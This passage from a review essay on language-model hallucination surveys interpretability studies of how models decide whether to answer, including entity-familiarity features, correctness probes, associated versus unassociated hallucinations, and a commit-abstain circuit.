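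Other replications also distinguish detection from control. According to Che and Li, Galeone and colleagues (2026) found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that steers a model to decline to answer. In a replication on Alibaba's Qwen, Vicentino (2026) found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration and ablating several increased hallucination.

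### A default tendency to decline

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the same kind of decision. They gave it the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation. Haiku continued with "Pickleball", the kind of guess that pretraining encourages. When they put the same question in a user's message, its reply was an apology and a statement that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

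In the attribution graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features received input from others that are active whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Haiku therefore tends to decline in that format unless something prevents it.

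A group of "unknown name" features also activated the "can't answer" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names were enough to activate this group, so it too seems to be active by default when a prompt contains a name.

The researchers then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". In simplified form:

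"can't answer" activity = default input + "unknown name" input − "known entity" and "known answer" input

On this account, Haiku declines because nothing in the prompt switches off its default of declining, so it does not have to detect that Batkin is unknown. Its reply describes failing to find a record, but the graph shows no search for one.

Experiments that activated or suppressed these features supported the account. When the researchers activated the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave one-word answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

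Contrary to the account's prediction, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline, possibly because the features for Jordan continued to suppress the "can't answer" group. The interventions that did work had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li later found the same weakness in Gemma's features by testing them at natural values, and nobody has published that test for Haiku's features. The evidence for Haiku also comes from only a handful of prompts.

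### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

The same circuit may explain a hallucination that arose without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, it answered that it could not confidently name a specific paper.

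For Batson, the graph resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active and none of the known-answer features were. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Haiku invented a paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and these suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the active known-entity and known-answer features down far enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

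| Question | Normal response | Features changed | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Known entity and known answer, activated | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Known answer, suppressed | Sometimes suggests uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Unknown name, activated | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Known answer, activated | Invents a paper |
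| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by others | Known entity and known answer, suppressed | Eventually declines |

In the Karpathy case, his name probably activates features for a known entity, which switch off Haiku's default of declining to answer, and Haiku then has to produce a title. It associates him with deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible choice. No step in this sequence tests whether Haiku has retrieved one of his own papers. Calling these features "known answer" features is therefore misleading, because they were active when Haiku did not give a known answer. They may respond to familiar names, or to the kinds of question the model can usually answer.

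The graph does not rule out that Haiku had learned the title of one of Karpathy's papers but failed to extract it, as Llama-2 often seemed to do with the facts that Yu and colleagues tested. Whether or not Haiku had learned a title, the familiar name had already stopped it from abstaining.

If this mechanism is common, false answers about famous people should often draw on real associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found this pattern in Llama-3-8B, using Wikipedia page views to measure popularity. For the least popular subjects, 5 per cent of the model's answers were correct, 1 per cent were false but built on a real association with the subject, and 94 per cent were false without one. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent. The share of false answers built on a real association therefore rose from about 1 per cent to 29 per cent.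 These errors are harder for users to notice because they fit what is true of the person.

A famous name can also draw a model to a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions whose options differed in popularity. The models' confidence stayed at about 0.54 to 0.59 whether they chose an obscure or a famous option, but their accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices to 0.03 for famous ones. The size of that fall depends on how often the questions used a famous name as a wrong option. The result is clearer for questions whose correct answer was "None of the above", where the models chose that answer 11 per cent of the time and the most famous name 34 per cent of the time.

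Models can also claim to recognise names that belong to no one. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of the invented names used as a control. An invented name can resemble real ones, so it may activate some of the same features inside the model, but the researchers looked only at what the models said, so the test can't show whether this happened.

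### Evidence from other languages

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, distinguished familiarity with a name from answering correctly in Bielik, a family of Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked the models in Polish who or what each entity was, using 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. He measured how concentrated a model's activity was across the neurons of an MLP before it began to answer.

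This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and every group. It did about as well at separating famous names from real but obscure ones, so it was not just detecting strange spellings. (The number of tokens in an athlete's name gave an AUROC of up to 0.68 by itself, which is too low to explain the result.)

The smallest model was already near the maximum on this test, yet it gave reliably correct answers about very few athletes. For each of the 42 famous athletes, Brzezinka sampled five answers and counted the athlete only if all five were correct. From the smallest model to the largest, the totals were 0, 2, 10 and 19. More lenient marking, which forgave omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised them to 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such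 as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

Bielik also had no strong tendency to decline. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, the models declined twice and hedged once. A model can therefore have a signal for familiarity and still answer when that signal is absent. Haiku presumably declines by default because its training as an assistant taught it not to guess.

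Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 to detect questions that have no valid answer. Some questions, in five languages, asked about entities that do not exist. Others, in eight languages, contained a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" Probes trained on one language worked best on others in the middle and upper-middle layers, close to where Ferrando and colleagues found their features. But even at Qwen2.5-7B's best layer for transfer, a probe trained on English was 89 per cent accurate on English and 79 per cent on Khmer.

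The models did not always use this information. Qwen2.5-7B correctly handled 20 per cent of Vietnamese questions with a false premise, and 44 per cent after a hint that the premise might be false. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully use the information it represents. But every question in that comparison had a false premise, so the score would also have risen if the hint had only made the model more likely to reject any premise.

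### Self-knowledge or a guess from fame

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features may be a form of self-knowledge, because the features carry information about the model's own capabilities, though this self-knowledge may be limited to recalling facts. Their labelling method gives the idea some support. The team sorted entities by what each model could answer, whereas Brzezinka chose his famous names in advance and used the same list for every model.

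Ferrando and colleagues found weaker support when they questioned Gemma directly. They asked, "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and measured how strongly it preferred "Yes" to "No". It leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown feature on known entities reduced this preference, and strengthening the known feature on unknown entities raised it slightly. The features can therefore influence what Gemma says about its knowledge, but its normal answers were poor reports of what it knew.

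Models usually know more about famous people than about obscure ones. In Li and Shi's data, the identity of the entity explained 56 per cent of the variation in whether a model recognised it, while the identity of the model explained only 9 per cent. A model could therefore predict its own knowledge fairly well just by estimating how famous someone is, as an outsider could.

A new song may be famous, but a model whose training ended before its release has not learned about it. The features' response to such songs in Ferrando and colleagues' work suggests that the features track the model's exposure to a name rather than the name's current fame. In that limited sense, they carry information about the model. But exposure to a name, such as Haiku's exposure to Karpathy's, does not imply knowledge of any particular fact.

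Li and Shi compared models' claims to recognise entities with what those models had shown they knew. They found that the claims reflected how well known an entity was overall rather than what the individual model knew. They conclude that this sort of introspection draws on how prominent a name is in training text generally.

A better test of self-knowledge would hold fame constant and measure whether a signal still separates the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. Brzezinka came close by looking only at the famous athletes. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 for the largest Bielik model, but the result is based on 42 people, and he calls it suggestive. Results were inconsistent for other models and marking thresholds, and one probe scored below the level he had set to rule out chance. The concentration measure, which had been almost perfect at detecting famous names, was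 no better at this task than the model's uncertainty about its first word.

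## What internal signals track: truth, recall or the wording of the question

Researchers have often predicted a model's mistakes by training probes on its activations. Some take this as evidence that a model internally represents when its answer is wrong, even when it states that answer confidently. If they are right, developers could catch many hallucinations by reading this signal, without teaching the model new facts.

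But a probe can predict mistakes without reading anything about truth. Suppose a researcher trains one on a model's answers to questions about people's parents, and most of the right answers are about famous people. The probe could then separate right answers from wrong ones by reading any of these properties:

- truth: whether the answer is correct
- recall: whether the model has retrieved something it learned about the person, which may or may not be what the user asked for
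- uncertainty: how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers
- surface traits: the wording, length or topic of the question, or how famous the person is

Only a probe that detects truth would support the strong claim. The four properties tend to occur together, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them a probe detects. The same doubt applies to Ferrando and colleagues' features for known names and to the H-Neurons. To resolve it, researchers need cases where some of the properties are present without the others, such as a confident false answer about a famous person.

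### The case for internal knowledge of errors

In an early study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters passages with questions, some of which the passages did not answer. The models usually answered those questions anyway, unless the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable.

The researchers then trained linear probes on 800 questions per dataset, using last-layer activations at the first token of the response. They scored both the models and the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses unanswerable questions or flags answerable ones. On questions from Google users, Flan-UL2's own responses scored only 13.8, while a probe on its activations scored 87.3. A probe on the first layer, which represents a token without its context, scored 42.2.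 Telling Flan-UL2 how to reply if the passage had no answer raised its own score to 83.9, so the model could act on the information when given that instruction.

Slobodkin and colleagues also edited Flan-UL2's activations as it began its response, removing the information that a linear probe could use. The model's score at identifying unanswerable questions, this time on the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, fell from 50.1 to 31.2. This suggests the model normally makes some use of that information, although the removal also reduced its accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1 to 82.0 per cent.

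However, whether a passage contains an answer is a fact about the input. A model could detect that a passage and a question don't match without having any signal for whether its own claims about the world are true.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether four models had answered correctly on ten datasets, which covered trivia, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. Their probes read the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas most earlier probes read the last token of the question or of the response.

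On TriviaQA, probing Mistral-7B-Instruct at the answer token instead of at the end of the response raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score based on the answer tokens' probabilities was 0.75. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the probe scored 0.83 and the best probability-based method scored 0.79. A probe at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, reached 0.76, so much of the signal may concern the question and the model's general ability to answer it.

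In another experiment, they sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose the one it scored as most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of question. The gains were large when the model mostly gave a wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. All 30 answers responded to the same question, so the probe could not have based its choice on the question's difficulty or the fame of its subject. This is the best evidence here that activations carry information about whether a particular answer is correct.

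But the information does not seem to form a general signal of truth. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on, it usually scored above 0.5, but rarely did better than token probabilities alone. The test was lenient, since they also credited probes that consistently ranked answers backwards. Probes did transfer between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have many signals of correctness, each specific to a skill.

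The probes also identified some types of error better than others. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, asked whether a model's activations also indicate, before it answers, that it will recall a particular fact. A signal for known names is not enough to predict this, because Gemma 2 2B knew only some of the facts about 1,865 of the 3,669 players, films, cities and songs in their dataset. They gave the model statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and trained a probe on its activations at the last token.

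The probe separated "known" from "forgotten" facts with an AUROC of about 0.90. Putting the film's title in quotation marks lowered this only to 0.88, but adding three other facts about the same entity lowered it to 0.77. The signal was absent from the smallest model tested, which had 70 million parameters.

The labels limit what this result can show. Tamoyan and colleagues called a fact known if more tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most probable tokens than in the least probable 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and forgotten if the reverse was true. Gemma could therefore have got a "known" fact wrong, with the right answer ranked 400th. Facts between the two bands, which would be the hardest to classify, had neither label. The probe is good at detecting whether the right answer is available to the model, which is closer to recall than to truth.

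### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

A model can also answer wrongly by recalling something real about the subject that doesn't answer the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that internal signals cannot reliably detect these errors, because activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned. The paper divides hallucinations into two kinds.

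In an unassociated hallucination, the false answer doesn't depend on anything the model learned about the subject. For example, a model may give Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a woman it learned nothing about. In an associated hallucination, the false answer comes from a strong association with the subject. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, which is actually Honolulu, because its training text often mentions him together with Chicago. The same association would produce the right answer to the question of where he taught law.

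The experiments used questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. To sort the false answers, the researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended heavily on the name. They labelled a false answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

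They then traced both kinds of hallucination through the steps of factual recall. At the name, activations were about as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to about 5 per cent smaller for unassociated hallucinations. In the middle layers, attention carried a strong signal from the name to the end of the prompt for correct answers and associated hallucinations. The signal was weaker for unassociated hallucinations.

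This affected the activations from which the model produced its answer. By layer 25, the activations for different people had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 in both correct answers and associated hallucinations (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). For unassociated hallucinations, the average was still about 0.5. When the model has little information about a person, its activations depend more on the wording that all the prompts share.

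Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because the researchers labelled hallucinations as associated when they depended on the name. They acknowledge this, and point out that corrupting the activations at the name or at the end of the prompt also had similar effects on both kinds of answer. But this check is not fully independent of the labelling, since an answer that depends on attention to a name will usually also depend on the information stored there.

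The detection results are more informative. If the model had a separate signal for truth, a probe could have used it to distinguish a true answer from a false one even when both depended on the name. Instead, every detector became much weaker. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector reads | Unassociated hallucinations against correct answers | Associated hallucinations against correct answers |
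|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which can be looked up without access to the model, detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from tracking how famous the person is. Page views and answer probability did no better than guessing on associated hallucinations, because the people were well known and the model gave its wrong answers high probability.

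The best probe's AUROC on associated hallucinations was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is clearly above chance. Some information about correctness may therefore remain, but too little to detect these hallucinations reliably. At one threshold, a detector caught 60 per cent of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of correct answers. At the same threshold, it caught 87 per cent of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of correct answers.

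Training the model to decline to answer had the same problem. After fine-tuning on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, Llama declined 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined 28 per cent of questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5 per cent of those it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. Fine-tuning on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that type to only 33 per cent.

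These detectors mostly use internal signals from before the model answers, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer token. A probe on that token might detect associated hallucinations better. But their probes had trouble identifying questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests that confident errors are hard to detect from that token too.

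The two kinds of hallucination resemble the errors that Yu and colleagues sorted by whether the right answer had appeared in the model's MLPs. The categories are not the same, because a model can draw on some association with the subject, and so produce an associated hallucination, even if it never learned the right answer. Llama 3 was also less certain when it had no association to draw on, while Yu and colleagues found slightly more certainty when the right answer was missing from the MLPs.

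### Separating uncertainty from error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from error inside the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities that each model gave to the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest.

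Dividing each group into correct and incorrect answers gave four sets of questions. To find features related to uncertainty, Patel and colleagues compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones. To find features related to error, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. Some sparse-autoencoder features were more active in only one of these comparisons, and others in both. They then suppressed features of each kind at the last token of the prompt:

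| Features in Llama that were more active for | Number found | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers only | 700 | Accuracy often fell, by about 10 percentage points for the worst single feature |
| Wrong answers only | 255 | Accuracy barely changed for 68 per cent of the 137 features tested |
| Both | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features raised accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent and cut entropy by 75 per cent |

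Only some of the uncertainty features that the paper calls essential are needed for accuracy. The researchers tested 160 in Llama and found 63 that could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 together made little difference.

The gain from suppressing the mixed features needs similar caution. The researchers chose the 55 features because suppressing each one individually had lowered entropy without reducing accuracy, although they measured the combined effect on new questions. In Gemma, the equivalent gain was only 0.2 percentage points. In both models, suppression made the answers much more confident but barely more accurate, which is good evidence that confidence and correctness can change separately.

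The features that respond only to error matter most for the strong claim, but the evidence for them is weak. They differed much less between groups than the strongest uncertainty features did, and suppressing them had almost no effect. Which features fell into this category also depended on how the researchers defined confidence. When the researchers split the questions at the median instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5 per cent of these features in Llama stayed in the category. Most of the others now responded to uncertainty as well.

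A signal can be useful even if it doesn't track error alone. Using only three of the mixed features, all from one middle layer, Patel and colleagues predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79. When the model answered only the 53 per cent of questions it was likely to get right, judging by these features, its accuracy rose from 62 to 81 per cent. Out of every 100 questions, it would give about 10 wrong answers instead of 38, but also about 43 right ones instead of 62.

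### How much a reader could learn from the text

If a classifier given only the text predicts errors as well as a probe does, the probe's success is not evidence of special self-knowledge. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made this comparison for unanswerable questions in six recent models. Their text classifier was given the words in each text but not their order (a "bag of words").

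One study examined three reasons why a question may be unanswerable: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage omits the answer, or nobody knows the answer. Probes transferred well between two datasets of maths problems, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97, and between two datasets of passages, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. A bag-of-words classifier did far worse than the probes on all four datasets. It scored only 0.24 and 0.48 on the two datasets that contained pairs of almost identical texts, one answerable and one not. The activations must therefore contain more than the vocabulary of the question.

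Transfer between maths and passages was much less consistent. It depended on the model, the layer and the datasets, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.94 with one choice of layer.

Within one dataset, probes almost perfectly separated answerable questions from questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. The probes were close to chance when transferred to one of the maths datasets. This poor transfer may partly reflect wording, because the first dataset took its answerable questions from trivia collections written in a different style, and the bag of words also reached 0.94 on it. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that the words could predict, transfer to maths improved in some models. They leave open whether models represent the two kinds of unanswerability separately.

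Conversations were a harder test for probes. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 dialogues in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time, and tested whether a probe could detect when the model had enough information to finish the task. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC of only 0.20 to 0.55. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the cases backwards.

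New probes trained on the dialogues reached about 0.93, but so did a simple measure of how far the conversation had progressed. When the researchers compared only messages at the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and the bag of words scored 0.79. The activations contained the information, but there was no sign that the probes detected anything beyond the user's words.

A probe's training examples can also affect what it detects. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on unanswerable questions with their original, unhelpful passages, and others on the same questions with the passages deleted. Probes trained without those passages can succeed in training just by detecting that a passage is missing. When every new question came with a passage, keeping the passages in training raised the AUROC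 from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma 2 9B. On another dataset, keeping them improved even a classifier that used only the number of words in the question and passage. Zhang and colleagues caution that predicting whether a passage supports an answer is different from predicting whether the model will answer correctly.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared probes with readers of the visible text during reasoning. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It solved logic puzzles by writing out its reasoning before answering.

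Kirin had earlier read the activations just before the line marked as the final answer. In an audit of one set of puzzles, however, 56 per cent of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so a probe could have succeeded by checking an answer that was already written. Kirin therefore limited the next test to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses in which an automatic check found an answer within those tokens.

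The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens. This looked like a strong internal warning, but hard puzzles also produce more mistakes. On 1,164 new puzzles, a baseline that combined token probabilities with features of the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681. The probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the uncertainty in the gain was large enough to include zero. (One of the baseline's features was which option was correct, which a real user would not know.)

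To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared correct and incorrect responses to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so its scores reflected more than difficulty. However, a bag-of-words model using the puzzle and the same 48 tokens did so in 75 per cent of pairs.

The probe also worked mainly when the incorrect response would reach its answer before the correct one did. In a larger group of pairs, it chose correctly in 76 per cent of those cases and 52 per cent of the others. It may have detected that the model was about to answer hastily, which was also evident from the opening words. On school maths problems and in another version of the model, the probe's results were not distinguishable from chance when responses to the same question were compared.

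If a model's output text predicts correctness as well as a probe of its internal states does, the probe's success does not show that the model has private access to whether its answer is correct. The model may still have an internal signal, because an internal state may shape the words it writes, including its reasoning.

### The version of the claim that the results allow

A model's activations often carry information about whether it has something to answer from, such as a passage that contains the answer or strong associations with the subject. This helps predict errors caused by missing information, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that activations indicate whenever an answer is wrong.

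Within one kind of task, activations may also carry some information about whether a specific answer is correct. The best evidence is that Orgad and colleagues' probe could choose well among different answers to the same question. But their probes transferred poorly to tasks that needed other skills, and detectors were weak when a false answer came from a strong association. None of these studies found a general signal of truth that models use to check their answers.

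If a probe does not flag an answer about a famous person, that is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than the probe's overall AUROC suggests. The probe could have scored well while missing most of the confident mistakes about famous people if most errors in its test set were guesses about obscure ones.

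## Having a warning signal, deciding to answer and stating confidence

A model with an internal signal that it cannot answer a question may still answer and sound certain. If asked who first travelled to Mars, it could register that the question has no answer, name someone anyway and then say it is 95 per cent sure. Something can go wrong at each stage. The signal may be missing, the model may answer despite the signal, or it may state a confidence that doesn't match how likely the answer is to be right.

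### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model chooses between abstention and commitment, which means giving a substantive answer. They measured the choice at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. First they ran the models on 1,000 unanswerable questions and recorded the tokens with which abstentions began, such as the start of "Unanswerable" or "Insufficient evidence". They counted every other token in the vocabulary as an answering token. They then defined a margin:

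margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In a made-up example where the best answering token has a logit of 14 and the best abstaining token has a logit of 12.5, the margin is 1.5 and the answering token is about 4.5 times as likely.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin splits into one too:

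margin = fixed terms + contribution of each attention head and MLP

A component's contribution is positive if its output points towards the best answering token and away from the best abstaining one. To continue the invented example, suppose the fixed terms contribute 0.5, the components in the early and middle layers 4, and some late components 1, for a running total of 5.5. If the other late components then contribute −4, the margin ends at 1.5 and the model answers. It would have abstained only if they had contributed less than −5.5. In a real case from the paper, Qwen 3.5 4B ended with a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, even though late components pushed towards abstention.

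Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets. One contains questions with no definite answer, another pairs questions with passages that don't answer them, and the third has questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. The sign of the margin matched what the model did next in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 and a minimum of 0.640 across models and datasets. Since the margin is calculated from the final residual stream, the stream must contain information about whether a question is answerable. Yet on average 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

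Nguyen and colleagues describe these cases as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model answers despite having a signal that it should not. That may be too strong for individual questions, because the AUROC shows only that the signal exists on average. A particular question may have a positive margin because the model detected nothing wrong with it. The models also made the opposite mistake, leaning towards abstaining on 32 per cent of answerable questions.

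### Which components make the decision

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method called causal gating, which works in three steps:

1. They attach a dial to every attention head and MLP, which scales its output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and leave the model's own weights unchanged. They adjust all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
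2. From those settings, they continue the adjustment with added pressure to turn every dial up. If a dial stays below 0.5 anyway, they call the component abstention-promoting.
3. They go back to the settings from step 1 and continue with pressure to turn every dial down. If a dial stays above 0.5 anyway, they call the component commitment-promoting.

A component whose dial simply follows the pressure matters little to the decision. The remaining components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of each model's components, with a median of 5.2 per cent. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLPs.

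The two labels are easy to misread. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they reflect how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, and not simply the direction in which it pushes. The adjustment turns a component's dial up if the component favours answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions, as a good warning signal should, would therefore keep its dial up and be labelled commitment-promoting.

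This helps to explain why, oddly, the models answered more often when the ablation experiments removed the commitment-promoting components. Switches from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4 per cent). The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random components was removed. The commitment-promoting components therefore carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question. Removing the abstention-promoting components also produced more answers, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03, because most of the switches were on borderline questions.

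Amplifying the components gives better evidence for their labels. When the researchers multiplied the output of the commitment-promoting components by up to 3, the models answered more unanswerable questions (41.8 per cent, up from 29.6) and declined fewer answerable ones (21.0 per cent, down from 32.0). Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had the opposite effect on both.

Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but even when the abstention-promoting ones were multiplied by 1,000, the model still answered many unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention-promoting components have an intrinsically weaker effect. However, at such extreme strengths one component's output is far larger than everything else in the residual stream, so the result is weak evidence of how the model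 normally works.

Commitment-promoting components also tend to act in earlier layers than abstention-promoting ones. In every model, the first 60 to 70 per cent of the layers contained more than twice as many commitment-promoting components as abstention-promoting ones, and the running counts became nearly equal only close to the end. On unanswerable questions, the running total of the margin rose through the first 80 per cent of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through, then fell too little for the model to abstain.

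On this account, a model answers an unanswerable question because a late correction fails to overcome an earlier push towards answering. But the running total counts only each component's direct effect on the output tokens, so it misses early components that work by influencing later ones. The order also differs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the "can't answer" features are active by default and a familiar name suppresses them. Both accounts could be right, since the Haiku experiments tested names, while these experiments used questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

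### Using the circuit to abstain better

If the components contain more information than the model acts on, a separate classifier should be able to make better decisions from them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of the 16 to 64 components in each model's circuit, using half of the questions and testing on the rest. They compared it with the model's own margin and with several existing detectors. These are averages over the ten models:

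| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own margin | Whether the margin is below zero | 0.78 | 69% |
| Random components | Contributions from outside the circuit | 0.76 | 69% |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies between repeated answers | 0.53 | 55% |
| HaloScope | Activations, reduced to a few directions | 0.71 | 67% |
| HaMI | Full activations at selected tokens | 0.84 | 79% |
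| Network trained on the circuit | Contributions of the circuit's components | 0.86 | 81% |

The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because the method detects answers that change when the model tries again, and a model may give much the same answer to an unanswerable question every time. HaMI performed nearly as well as the new network and outperformed it in 7 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, but it used far more of the model's activations.

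Most of the network's gain came from models declining fewer answerable questions. The share they declined fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. If half the test questions were unanswerable, the reported accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions to which models hallucinated an answer fell only from about 30 per cent to about 25 per cent.

Without further training, the network also beat the model's own margin on two new datasets, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The tests included two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, whose circuits the researchers had located separately. No baseline used only the wording of the question. Kamiński and colleagues found that wording alone can predict answerability well on some datasets, so part of the network's success could come from cues in the wording.

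The study covers only open models of modest size and only unanswerable questions. It doesn't explain why a model gets an answerable question wrong, as Haiku did when asked about Karpathy's paper.

Researchers can't inspect the largest commercial models in this way, but they can test how those models decide whether to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT families on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a false option in its place. Both versions also included the option "I abstain from answering".

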